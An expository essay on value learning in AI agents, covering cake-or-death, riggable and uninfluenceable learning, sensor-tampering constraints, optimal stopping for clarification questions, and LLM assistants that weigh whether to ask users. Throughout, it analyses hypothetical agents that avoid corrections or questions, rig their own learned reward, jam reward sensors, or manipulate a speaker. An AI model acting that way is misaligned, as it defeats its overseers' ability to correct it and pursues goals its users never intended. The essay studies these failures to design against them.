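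Averaging the two reward functions instead of picking the likelier one reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A delivery home now scores 0.6 and a delivery to the office 0.4. Passing the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the robot would still accept a penalty of up to 0.08 to take the detour. If it instead scored both routes with the posterior it would have after meeting the user, passing the restaurant would be worth 1 and the detour 0.6.

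The problem doesn't arise if an expert demonstrates the task first and the robot acts only after it has finished learning. But a robot that asks questions when it is unsure has to learn and act at the same time. Making the robot ignore corrections doesn't solve the problem either, because it would then deliver to the wrong place even if the user protested.

Everitt and Hutter raise a similar worry about an agent that updates its probabilities after every reward but always plans with its current ones. Its goal changes at each step, so it has a reason to prevent its own future learning. In the extreme case, it would modify itself to remove its ability to learn.

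### Christiano's two remedies

One remedy is for the robot to learn the user's preferences about how it learns. If asked whether the robot should take a detour to avoid being corrected, she would say no, and the robot can learn that preference the same way it learns where she wants her deliveries. It would then be learning something closer to instructions than to her values, because she doesn't care deeply about how a robot makes inferences. Agents that do whatever their user would approve of work this way, as do agents that imitate their user. They can still seek information, because the user would want them to.

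The other remedy is Dewey's rule, which scores each history with the posterior at the end of that history. This gives the robot a fixed but indirect definition of what is good. Only its factual beliefs change, including its beliefs about where the user wants the parcel, so the planning algorithm treats evidence about the user's wishes exactly as it treats evidence about the traffic.

Christiano finds the fixed definition more intuitively attractive. But it becomes complicated when the robot can't compute the posterior, and designers must decide how to aggregate preferences across candidate utility functions. Learning preferences about the process is less principled but easier to adapt to agents with limited memory and approximate inference. He thinks both approaches are viable and at least one is necessary, and he doesn't consider the problem a serious obstacle.

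The two remedies give the agent quite different reasons to collect evidence about the intended utility function. An agent with the fixed definition seeks evidence because it expects the evidence to improve its decisions. An agent that follows the user's preferences about learning asks only as much as the user would think sensible, so it depends on her judgement of how much evidence it needs.

### When the agent can predict its own change of mind

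Using the future posterior fixes the first version of cake or death. The post then describes a more sophisticated version in which the agent still avoids asking. This version has three possible worlds: the agent asks and hears "cake", the agent asks and hears "death", or the agent doesn't ask. The utilities remain equally likely in the world where it doesn't ask.

Now suppose the agent works out, perhaps from knowing the programmer well, that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will certainly end up making a cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, the odds stay even, so three deaths have an expected value of 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, because its learning rule takes the answer into account only after the agent hears it, even though the agent can already predict it.

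A comment by the writer of the follow-up post *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* compares this to a child who wants a cookie. If he asks his mother, she will say that taking one is wrong. He doesn't consider it wrong until she says it is, so he takes the cookie without asking.

In the proof of Good's theorem, the posteriors after the possible observations had to average back to the prior. Here the probability of "cake is right" is 0.5 before the question, and the agent knows that it will be 1 afterwards. The remedy in *Cake, or death!* is to require what the post calls "conservation of expected correctness":

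the expected value of P(U is correct) after action a = P(U is correct), for every action a and every candidate U

The agent may still expect to learn a lot. If it gives "cake" and "death" equal probability and can't predict the programmer's answer, asking can make it certain of either one. But it can't take an action that it expects to move its beliefs in a particular direction. The follow-up post reformulates the condition so that any two actions must give each utility function the same expected probability, since doing nothing is also an action. An agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" must then already believe that cake is right, even if it never asks.

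A commenter on the original post questioned whether the problem exists. He argued that in decision theory, a possible world should specify what would happen under each of the agent's strategies, including the answers to questions it never asks. There are then two worlds, one where the programmer would say "cake" and one where the programmer would say "death". An agent that knows the answer would be "cake" knows it is in the first world, where a cake is worth 1 and three deaths are worth nothing, so it gains nothing by not asking.

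This objection seems right about how to design the agent. It does not show that every agent with a rule for P(U | H) will behave well, because designers can write a rule that depends on the answers the agent has actually heard. Saying that a world includes unheard answers also leaves open which answers count, which matters when people disagree.

The follow-up post gives an example in which even conservation may not be enough. An agent gets one attempt to produce either a cake or a death. One task is easy and always succeeds, while the other is hard and succeeds with probability 0.1. The agent doesn't know which task is hard or which is right, and all four combinations are equally likely. An attempt at either task has an expected utility of (1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.275. The agent then overhears someone it trusts say that the right task is the hard one. Cake and death are still equally likely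 to be right, but the agent can now expect at most 0.1, even if it learns everything else. The post concludes that the agent would prefer not to hear this and might manipulate the speaker to prevent it.

Several commenters objected that a Bayesian agent has no reason to avoid news just because it is bad. The calculation supports this objection. If the speaker is equally likely to say "hard" or "easy", the agent expects 0.05 after "hard" and 0.5 after "easy". These average to 0.275, which is also what it expects if it doesn't listen. If it already knows that the speaker would say "hard", it expects 0.05 whether or not it listens. The agent gains by not listening only if its learning rule ignores what it knows it would hear, as in the sophisticated case.

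The post's author agreed that a standard Bayesian agent would not avoid the news, but argued that designers can't assume every rule for learning values has this property. He suggested requiring conservation not only for statements about values alone but also for statements that combine values with facts, such as "the right task is the hard one".

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues later made these conditions precise. They call a learning process unriggable if, starting from any history, the agent expects the same average reward function whichever policy it follows. This average is taken first over reward functions, weighted by the probabilities P(R | h) that the process gives them after a complete history h, and then over the complete histories the policy might produce. The process is riggable if the agent can change this average by choosing a different policy.

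Uninfluenceable processes, where the agent can learn about the right reward function but not change it, meet a stronger condition. Write μ for an environment, which specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(μ | h) × P(R | μ)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's beliefs about the environment average back to its prior.

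An unriggable process is not necessarily uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues can always construct an uninfluenceable process that has the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The construction may need a larger set of environments and some odd reward functions.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whatever the child does. The child's beliefs about the parents determine what kind of learning process this is.

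Suppose the child knows that both parents would give the same answer but doesn't know what it is. Asking either parent reveals a fact about the world, so the process is uninfluenceable.

If the child instead thinks each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is the same whichever parent the child asks. But the process is influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines the right career.

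If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks a reward function by picking a parent. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking her gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives 1, so the child asks the mother. Yet asking the father scores higher under both reward functions: 10 rather than 9 under the banker function, and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function.

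Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never follows a policy that is certain to give up reward under every reward function. They also show that any riggable process can be made to produce this behaviour by relabelling the reward functions in a way that preserves averages.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability 0.5, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

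### The parents in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a standard agent and a "counterfactual" agent on a small grid where the father is one square from the start and the mother is two squares away. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The standard agent treats the two careers as equally likely until it asks a parent. The counterfactual agent maximises whatever reward function the mother would state if it went straight to her. The table gives the values of the optimal policies, assuming the mother's answer is correct.

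| What the agent knows at the start | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
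| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is another example of sophisticated cake or death. The agent knows both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them and takes the money. In the first row, the agent wastes four steps going to hear an answer it already knows, because only the spoken answer changes its reward function.

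The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers decided that the mother is right. In the third row, an experimenter who trusted the father would have scored the standard agent at 5.2. The experiment still shows that the standard agent can greatly overestimate its own success, and that training it longer would not help.

The counterfactual agent uses a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable. Designers pick a default policy and define the right reward function as the one the original process would have produced under that policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that will be written in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers instead to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on.

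This requires designers to settle a lot beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and that even "asking a parent" has to be defined. An uninfluenceable process can also be useless, like one that never learns, or harmful, like one that finds out what the owner wants and adopts the opposite.

The Bayesian value learner defined earlier does have an uninfluenceable process. In its posterior, the intended utility function is fixed before the agent acts, and observations only reveal that function. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, says that the problem of agents manipulating their own value selection can be fully solved for agents with probabilities over utility functions, but adds that nobody yet knew of general agents with the required features.

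In the papers example, the designers have to treat the owner's answer as evidence of whether the papers are worthless, rather than as the definition of "worthless". Suppose they define "worthless" as "the owner says the papers can go". The agent can then do better by asking when the owner is in a hurry and will say yes to anything, because shredding will be worth 3, whereas tidying would have been worth 1. If the answer is only evidence, the agent gains nothing by asking at that moment, because a hurried owner says yes whether or not the papers matter. The answer has the same probability under both candidates, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

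### Limiting which actions the agent may take

Everitt and Hutter's agent learns its utility function from rewards, and it has an incentive to jam its sensor if it takes every reading as the true utility. They address this by forbidding some of the agent's actions rather than changing how it interprets rewards.

The agent has two ways to predict the reward r it will see in a state s. B(r | s) is its ordinary prediction, which accounts for any changes it has made to its sensor. C(r | s) is the probability, given the agent's beliefs about utility functions, that the true utility of s is r. The two should agree when the sensor works. If the agent has jammed the sensor at 1, B gives probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C gives it much less unless most of the candidate utility functions assign that state a utility of 1. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree for every reward in every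 state the action could lead to. Everitt and Hutter call such actions consistency-preserving.

Conservation follows in one line. With C(u) for the prior probability of candidate u, and C(u | s, r) for its posterior after reward r in state s,

Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) ÷ C(r | s) = C(u)

because B(r | s) cancels C(r | s) and the probabilities C(r | s, u) add up to 1. The value of a permitted action then reduces to the expected utility of the resulting state under the prior. The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by tampering with it.

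In the chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to the intended utility function, u₁, and 1/3 to an alternative, u₂. Both give the neutral position 0, but u₁ gives losing −1 and u₂ gives it 1. An unconstrained agent loses on purpose and jams its reward sensor at 1. Only u₂ fits a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent becomes certain of u₂ and values the result at 1. The constrained agent can't use the jammed sensor, so it values losing at −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3 and chooses the neutral position, which is worth 0.

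Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, four kinds of sensor setting and 10 candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a sensor setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most parameter settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

The constraint is useful because designers don't have to list every way of tampering with a sensor. They still need B and C to agree whenever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this for realistic sets of candidates. Some tampering also passes the test. In the neutral position both candidates give 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 looks the same as a working one. The theorem removes the incentive to jam the sensor but doesn't stop the agent from jamming it by accident.

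The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The agent has no decisions left by the time it learns anything, so the theorem doesn't show whether a constrained agent would seek out separating evidence. Everitt and Hutter expect it would prefer a better-informed posterior, and they list the extension to many steps as future work.

### Refining one's own values

London and Mohseni prove a theorem related to Good's for an agent that thinks harder about what it values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first, neither sees dividing it as better than fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so both do better if they divide the orange that way.

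Formally, the agent splits an option A into two more specific versions that it had not considered, without knowing in advance what utility it will assign to each. The theorem shows that if A currently looks best, splitting it strictly raises the expected utility of the agent's best option, because the agent can then choose the better version instead of accepting an average of the two. For example, tidying the papers might be worth 1 because there are two equally likely places to put them, one worth 1.5 and the other 0.5. Working out which is which raises the value of tidying to 1.5.

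The result requires the agent's present valuation of A to equal the valuation it expects to have after reflection, which London and Mohseni call the Refinement Reflection Principle. The agent must also be uncertain about the outcome, with a continuous spread of possibilities, so that the two versions have zero probability of being exactly equal in value. Deciding to reflect must not itself be evidence about anything, and reflecting must not use up anything the agent values.

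The reflection principle has the same role here as conservation of expected correctness. It rules out an agent that expects reflection to push its values in a convenient direction, so the theorem doesn't apply to that failure. The theorem also measures improvement by the agent's own refined utilities. An agent that started with the wrong utility function could satisfy every condition and become better at pursuing it.

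London and Mohseni also extend the result to games, where free information about facts can hurt a player. They start from a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If one player splits an option, and the resulting changes in the two players' payoffs are independent and average zero, both players expect to gain at the best equilibrium of the new game. This independence is essential, and it fails in chess and poker because the rules keep the payoffs opposed however finely a player divides the options. For a single agent, they also drop the assumption that reflection is free. If each refinement uses up a fixed amount of utility and the gains shrink steadily, they find that the agent should stop once the next refinement would gain less than it uses up.

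## When a correctly designed agent stops asking

A value learner that scores the future correctly and can't steer its own learning has no reason to refuse evidence it can collect without any loss. But collecting most evidence involves some loss. A question takes up the owner's time, and an experiment means doing something other than what currently looks best. Eventually the agent expects the benefit of the next answer to be smaller than the loss from asking, so it stops asking and acts. This can be the right decision given everything the agent knows, even if it leaves the agent acting on the wrong utility function.

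### The stopping rule

Suppose that after a history h the agent can either take a final action or ask a question that lowers utility by c. If it acts now, it expects

A(h) = max over a of Σ_U P(U | h) × U(a)

If it asks and then carries on as well as it can, it expects

Q(h) = −c + Σ_o P(o | h) × V(h, o)

V(h, o) is the value of the agent's position after it hears answer o. In any position, V is the larger of A and Q. If the agent can choose between several questions, Q(h) is the value of asking the best one. The agent asks a question when Q(h) is larger than A(h), and otherwise it acts. The costs of earlier questions are the same whatever it does next, so they don't affect the comparison.

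Because V allows for further questions, Q(h) is the value of the best plan that begins with a question, whether the agent asks once and then acts or asks twenty times first. The rule sets no fixed level of confidence at which the agent should stop. An agent that is 60% sure may stop while one that is 99% sure keeps asking, if a mistake would be much worse for the second.

### Solving the papers example

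In the papers example, the answer "they can go" multiplies the odds that the papers are worthless by 4, and "I need those" divides those odds by 4. Opposite answers cancel, so the agent only needs to track the lead, the number of "they can go" answers minus the number of "I need those" answers. If it has to act at once, it should shred the papers when the probability that they are worthless is above 11/13 (odds of 5.5 to 1).

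| Lead | Odds that the papers are worthless | Value of acting now | Value of the best plan that begins with a question | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 36 to 1 | 2.65 (shred) | 2.55 | Shreds |
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 1.70 (shred) | 2.15 | Asks |
| −1 | 9 to 4 | 1 (tidy) | 1.52 | Asks |
| −2 | 9 to 16 | 1 (tidy) | 1.01 | Asks |
| −3 | 9 to 64 | 1 (tidy) | 0.80 | Tidies |

One can find these values by guessing where the agent stops and then checking the guess. Suppose it shreds at a lead of +1 and tidies at −3. The values of the three positions in between must then satisfy

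V₀ = −0.2 + 0.74 × 2.65 + 0.26 × V₋₁

V₋₁ = −0.2 + 0.615 × V₀ + 0.385 × V₋₂

V₋₂ = −0.2 + 0.416 × V₋₁ + 0.584 × 1

The multipliers are the probabilities of the two answers, given the agent's beliefs in each position. The solution is V₀ = 2.15, V₋₁ = 1.52 and V₋₂ = 1.01, and each is higher than the value of acting immediately.

Checking the two stopping points confirms the guess. At a lead of +1, another "they can go" would raise the value of shredding to 2.91, and "I need those" would return the agent to the starting position, worth 2.15. Asking is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.784 × 2.91 + 0.216 × 2.15 = 2.55, which is less than the 2.65 from shredding now. At a lead of +2 or more, shredding is worth at least 2.91, while any plan that starts with a question is worth at most 2.8, because no outcome is worth more than 3 and each question subtracts 0.2. At −3, asking is worth 0.80 and tidying is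 worth 1.

So the agent asks at least one question. If the owner says the papers can go, it shreds them immediately. Otherwise it keeps asking until the "they can go" answers are one ahead or the "I need those" answers are three ahead. It expects to ask 1.76 questions, and asking raises its expected utility from 1.7 to 2.15.

Now suppose the owner does value the papers. Each answer is then "they can go" with probability 0.2 and "I need those" with probability 0.8, and the agent shreds the papers if the lead reaches +1 before −3. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until he has won a set amount or lost everything he brought. With odds of 4 to 1 against him on each bet, a gambler who brings three coins and wants to win one succeeds with probability

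(4³ − 1) ÷ (4⁴ − 1) = 63/255 ≈ 0.25

The agent therefore shreds valued papers about a quarter of the time, mostly because the first answer is wrong with probability 0.2.

The agent's beliefs are nonetheless accurate. Whenever it shreds, it gives probability 1/37 to the papers being valued, and over many such offices 1 in 37 of its shreddings would be a mistake. An owner who needs the papers still has a 1 in 4 chance of losing them, because that figure covers only the offices where the papers are valued, while the 1 in 37 covers all the offices where the agent shreds.

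The prior can also stop the agent from asking. An agent that began with odds of 36 to 1 would satisfy both standing assumptions, but it would already be in the first row of the table, so it would shred the papers without asking anything. It would do this every time, even when the owner valued them.

This procedure is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for problems such as inspecting batches of goods. After each observation, an inspector divides the probability of the data so far under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and stops once this ratio leaves a fixed interval. In the papers example, the interval runs from 1/64 to 4. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

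An inspector would normally choose acceptable error rates and calculate the interval from them, whereas the value learner's interval comes from the prior, the utilities and the penalty for asking a question. The error rates result from that interval, so the 25% chance of shredding valued papers arose without anyone deciding it was acceptable.

### One question or a whole plan

Calculating the value of whole plans is hard outside toy problems, so many systems instead compare the expected utility of acting now with that of acting immediately after one more answer. The difference, before subtracting the utility lost by asking, is the one-step value of information.

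At a lead of +1, the expected gain from one more answer is exactly zero, because neither possible answer would change what the agent does. If the owner says "they can go", the agent shreds. If the owner says "I need those", the odds fall back to 9 to 1, and an agent that had to act would still shred.

At this point the agent still sees a 1 in 37 chance that shredding will turn out 11 worse than tidying, so learning the truth would gain it 11/37, or about 0.30, on average. That is more than the 0.2 it loses by asking a question, so it would ask if the owner's answers were always right. But the answers are right only 80% of the time, so the agent would need several to change its mind, and the best plan for collecting them has a lower expected value than shredding now.

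The one-step value is also zero at a lead of −2, because the agent would tidy after either answer. But here the best plan is to ask, because a run of "they can go" answers could still change the agent's choice back to shredding, and the expected gain from that possibility is slightly larger than the utility lost by asking the questions.

An agent that used the one-step rule at every turn would therefore stop at −2 instead of −3. This would barely lower its expected value, from the full planner's 2.154 to 2.152. The agent would shred valued papers with probability 15/63, or about 0.24.

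The shortcut can do much worse. Suppose shredding valued papers scores −100 instead of −10. The agent now shreds only at odds above 50.5 to 1. One "they can go" raises the odds to only 36 to 1, so the agent would tidy after either answer, and the one-step value of asking is zero from the start. A one-step agent therefore tidies without asking and scores 1, while the best plan, asking until the lead is +3 or −2, has an expected value of 1.67. Tidying is safe, but the one-step agent's odds stay at 9 to 1, and nine times out of ten the papers it keeps are rubbish.

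### When stopping does no harm

A smaller penalty for asking questions does not always protect the owner better. The table shows the best plan in the original example for several penalties.

| Cost per question | Best plan | Expected number of questions | Expected utility | Probability of shredding valued papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Shred without asking | 0 | 1.70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Ask once and follow the answer | 1 | 1.72 | 0.20 |
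| 0.2 | Stop at +1 or −3 | 1.8 | 2.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | Stop at +2 or −3 | 3.3 | 2.37 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | Stop at +3 or −5 | 5.3 | 2.68 | 0.02 |

A very small penalty per question does protect the owner, but lowering the penalty from 0.5 to 0.2 makes the agent more likely to shred papers the owner needs. At 0.5, the agent accepts the first answer, whereas at 0.2 it asks again after hearing "I need those", because it still thinks the papers are worthless with probability 0.69. Each further question gives the owner another chance to misspeak. Asking again is the right choice on average, but it leaves owners who need their papers worse off.

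An agent that learned the truth without having to ask would expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Not knowing the truth lowers this by 0.65 when the penalty per question is 0.2, and by about 0.12 when it is 0.02. Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the penalty. If the owner's answer settled what to do with ten such piles instead of one, all the stakes would be ten times as large, and the agent would follow the plan in the last row even at the original penalty of 0.2 per question.

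Raising only the penalty for the worst mistake also makes the agent more careful. If shredding valued papers scores −100, the full planner shreds them with probability 15/1023, about 1.5%. If the penalty is small, the agent may not ask at all. Suppose that shredding valued papers scores −1, which is only 2 worse than tidying them. Learning the truth would gain the agent 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average, exactly what it loses by asking one question, so even a perfectly reliable answer wouldn't be worth asking for. The agent shreds the papers without finding out what the owner wanted, but it loses at most 2 by doing so.

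The harm that stopping can do therefore depends on the final action's worst loss across the candidates still in doubt. In the original example, the worst loss is 2 for tidying and 11 for shredding. If the agent stops and tidies, the remaining doubt doesn't matter much. But the stopping rule doesn't ensure a small worst loss, because it weights each loss by the probability the agent assigns to it, and a 1/37 chance of losing 11 was small enough for the agent to accept.

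### Sellers who never find the right price

The papers example ends when the agent acts, but even an agent that goes on acting indefinitely, and sees what happens, may never learn the truth. Economists have studied this with a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on its price. Each price it tries earns money and gives evidence about demand. They call it "incomplete learning" when the best policy leaves the shop permanently ignorant.

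*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974, *Journal of Economic Theory*) treats a shop's prices like the arms of slot machines, which a gambler can learn about only by pulling them. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes the seller in Rothschild's model as choosing from a finite set of prices and valuing profits over an infinite future, with later profits discounted. Even the best policy for such a seller can, with positive probability, fail to identify the best price.

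Suppose, for example, that a seller can charge a low price, which earns 0.5 per customer for certain, or a high price, which earns 1 if the customer buys. The probability that a customer buys at the high price is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the seller initially thinks these are equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to start with the high price and switch permanently to the low price once refusals outnumber sales by two. Sales at the low price give no evidence about demand at the high price, so the seller's beliefs then stop changing. If the high price is actually better, the seller still abandons it with probability (0.2 ÷ 0.8)² = 1/16.

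A more patient seller is less likely to drop the high price wrongly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller waits until refusals outnumber sales by three, and the probability of this mistake falls to 1/64. The probability approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1, but it stays positive for any seller who discounts the future. The seller would also keep learning if sales at the low price gave evidence about demand at the high one.

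Rothschild's seller gets stuck partly because it has only a few prices to choose from. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (*Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control*), found that a seller can get stuck even when it can charge any price in a range, which might let it experiment with very small changes. According to Harrison and colleagues, McLennan's seller knows that one of two linear demand curves is correct. The curves cross at one price, where a sale is equally likely under both, so the seller learns nothing by charging it. For some choices of the curves, the best discounted policy can lead to that price and stay there.

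Harrison and colleagues illustrate the problem with two possible demand curves. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. A seller gives the second curve probability 2/3 and charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. Averaging the curves gives a purchase probability of 1 − 0.5p, so the best price is exactly 1. At that price, the chance of a sale is 0.5 under both curves, so the seller's beliefs never change and it keeps charging 1. If the second curve is correct, the seller earns an average of 0.5 per customer, when a price of 1.33 would earn 0.533.

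A smaller price experiment loses less revenue but provides proportionally less evidence. If the seller charges 1 + δ, its expected revenue from that customer falls by 0.5δ². The probabilities of a sale under the two curves differ by 0.6δ, and the evidence from one customer, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions, is about 0.72δ². Halving δ therefore cuts both the lost revenue and the evidence to a quarter. A patient seller may still find the experiment worthwhile, but an impatient one won't. Discounting is therefore crucial to McLennan's result, as Harrison and colleagues note.

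The seller in the example above thinks only about the next customer, while McLennan's seller plans for the whole future and understands that experiments are useful. Likewise, a value learner that plans with Dewey's rule takes the value of later evidence into account, but this alone does not guarantee that it will find the intended utility function.

*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988, *Econometrica*) moves from shops to a general decision-maker who controls a random process with unknown parameters over an infinite, discounted future. The decision-maker's beliefs converge under general conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some cases, but the paper constructs a class of examples where it isn't. So incomplete learning isn't limited to shops with a few prices or to two straight demand curves.

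Kiefer and Nyarko (1989) studied the case where the outcome is a linear function of the action plus noise. Wieland, in *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*, draws on their results to list three conditions that any final combination of belief and action must meet. Further evidence from the action must leave the belief unchanged, the belief must correctly predict the action's average result, and the action must be the best one for the next period, given the belief. The seller who charges 1 meets all three conditions with the wrong belief, and so does the agent in the earlier variant, which tidies every evening and correctly expects approval nine times out of ten.

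These conditions also suggest how to restore full learning. With a single control variable and a known distribution for the noise, Kiefer and Nyarko proved that the decision-maker learns the true parameters if its actions never settle on a single value. Two different actions are enough to determine a straight line if the decision-maker keeps taking both. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller choosing between two demand curves learns the right one exponentially fast if it always sets prices at which the curves' predicted probabilities of a sale differ by at least some minimum amount. They also adapted the short-sighted policy in two ways. Under both, the seller's total expected loss relative to a seller who knows the demand curve stays below a fixed limit, however many customers come.

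*Optimal Learning by Experimentation* (Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien, *Review of Economic Studies*, 1991) studies a general problem in which the decision-maker's payoff depends on its action, an unknown parameter and possibly noise. Wieland reports the paper's finding that local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness, are crucial to whether the decision-maker eventually reaches the highest possible payoff. For example, if the seller facing the demand curves could observe demand without noise, charging 1.01 once would reveal the right curve for an expected loss of 0.00005. Smooth payoffs keep the loss from a small experiment low, and without noise a small experiment is enough, but noise removes much of this advantage.

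Wieland also simulated how often a decision-maker gets stuck. He compared the best policy with one that repeatedly estimates the unknown parameters and acts as if the estimates were correct. With two unknown parameters, the second policy frequently left a long-lasting error in the decision-maker's beliefs and actions, while the best policy very rarely did. An earlier study with only one unknown parameter had found little difference between the two policies unless the uncertainty was very large. Wieland's simulations suggest that planning for future evidence removes most of the problem, at least in models like his, although the theorems show that it need not remove all of it.

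The usual remedy is to force some exploration. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, trace it to Herbert Robbins, who proposed in 1952 that a gambler should sometimes try other slot-machine arms on a schedule set in advance. They also show that a decision-maker that repeatedly estimates and acts can avoid getting stuck without forced experiments by limiting how much old data it uses. A value learner that maximises expected utility would adopt either remedy only if it expected to gain from it. Otherwise, the designers would have to impose the exploration, and some experiments, such as shredding a few papers to see whether the owner minds, are harmful.

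### Assistants that decide whether to ask

Two research groups have recently built the stopping rule into assistants that use large language models. Each assistant assigns probabilities to what a user might want and estimates how much one more answer from the user would improve its final action.

The assistant in *Value of Information* (2026) calculates the one-step value of each question minus a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. Dong and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task. Two were guessing games, in which it had to identify an animal from 100 candidates for a reward of 1, or a patient's illness from 15 for a reward of 10. In the other two, it had to recommend flights to users whose earlier choices it had seen, and buy products from a web shop after the researchers had removed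 details from the request.

They compared it with assistants that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves whether to ask, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. With Gemini on the two guessing games, the value-of-information assistant scored best at low costs, even against baselines whose settings the researchers had tuned separately for each cost:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information assistant | Best tuned baseline |
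|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the value-of-information assistant does worse than the best baseline, although the paper describes its results as matching or exceeding the best baselines. At a cost of 0.20, the best baseline asked nothing and scored 0, while the assistant asked questions whose benefit was smaller than their cost. A planner with accurate probabilities would not expect to do worse than an agent that never asks, so the result suggests that the assistant overestimated how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for animals.

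The assistant did respond to the stakes. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking about an illness for several rounds after the confidence threshold would have stopped it, because correctly diagnosing an illness was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar assistant, REVOIR, which describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language. A language model generates a handful of intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then predicts how a user with each intention would answer a question, works out what it would do after each answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the effort of reading the question and writing the reply.

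One test used ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of users' preferences, it satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users in those examples and 56.0% for new users. A model trained specifically to ask useful questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, it roughly matched that assistant with an eleventh of the questions.

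The other test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as those whose answers depend on the year or place. The researchers also tested a version of REVOIR that chose questions by how much they would reduce its uncertainty, and an assistant that asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions, and giving them more reasoning effort generally made them ask fewer.

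These results support the stopping rule as a way to complete a task without bothering the user too much. They don't show how often such an assistant would identify what the user wants if it had more time. Each conversation ends once the assistant acts or the user accepts its answer, and the scores measure the quality of the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that, in their setting, maximising reward does not reduce to discovering the user's intent. Dong and colleagues compare the assistant's likeliest hypothesis with the truth, but only to check whether its stated probabilities are accurate.

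An average score can also hide the kind of failure in the papers example, where an agent that follows the best possible plan still fails a quarter of the owners with the less common preference. To detect this, researchers would have to report results separately for users whose intentions the assistant initially thought unlikely. They would also have to use real people, since both studies rely on language models to play the user in at least some tasks. REVOIR also plans only one step ahead, which its designers list as a limitation.

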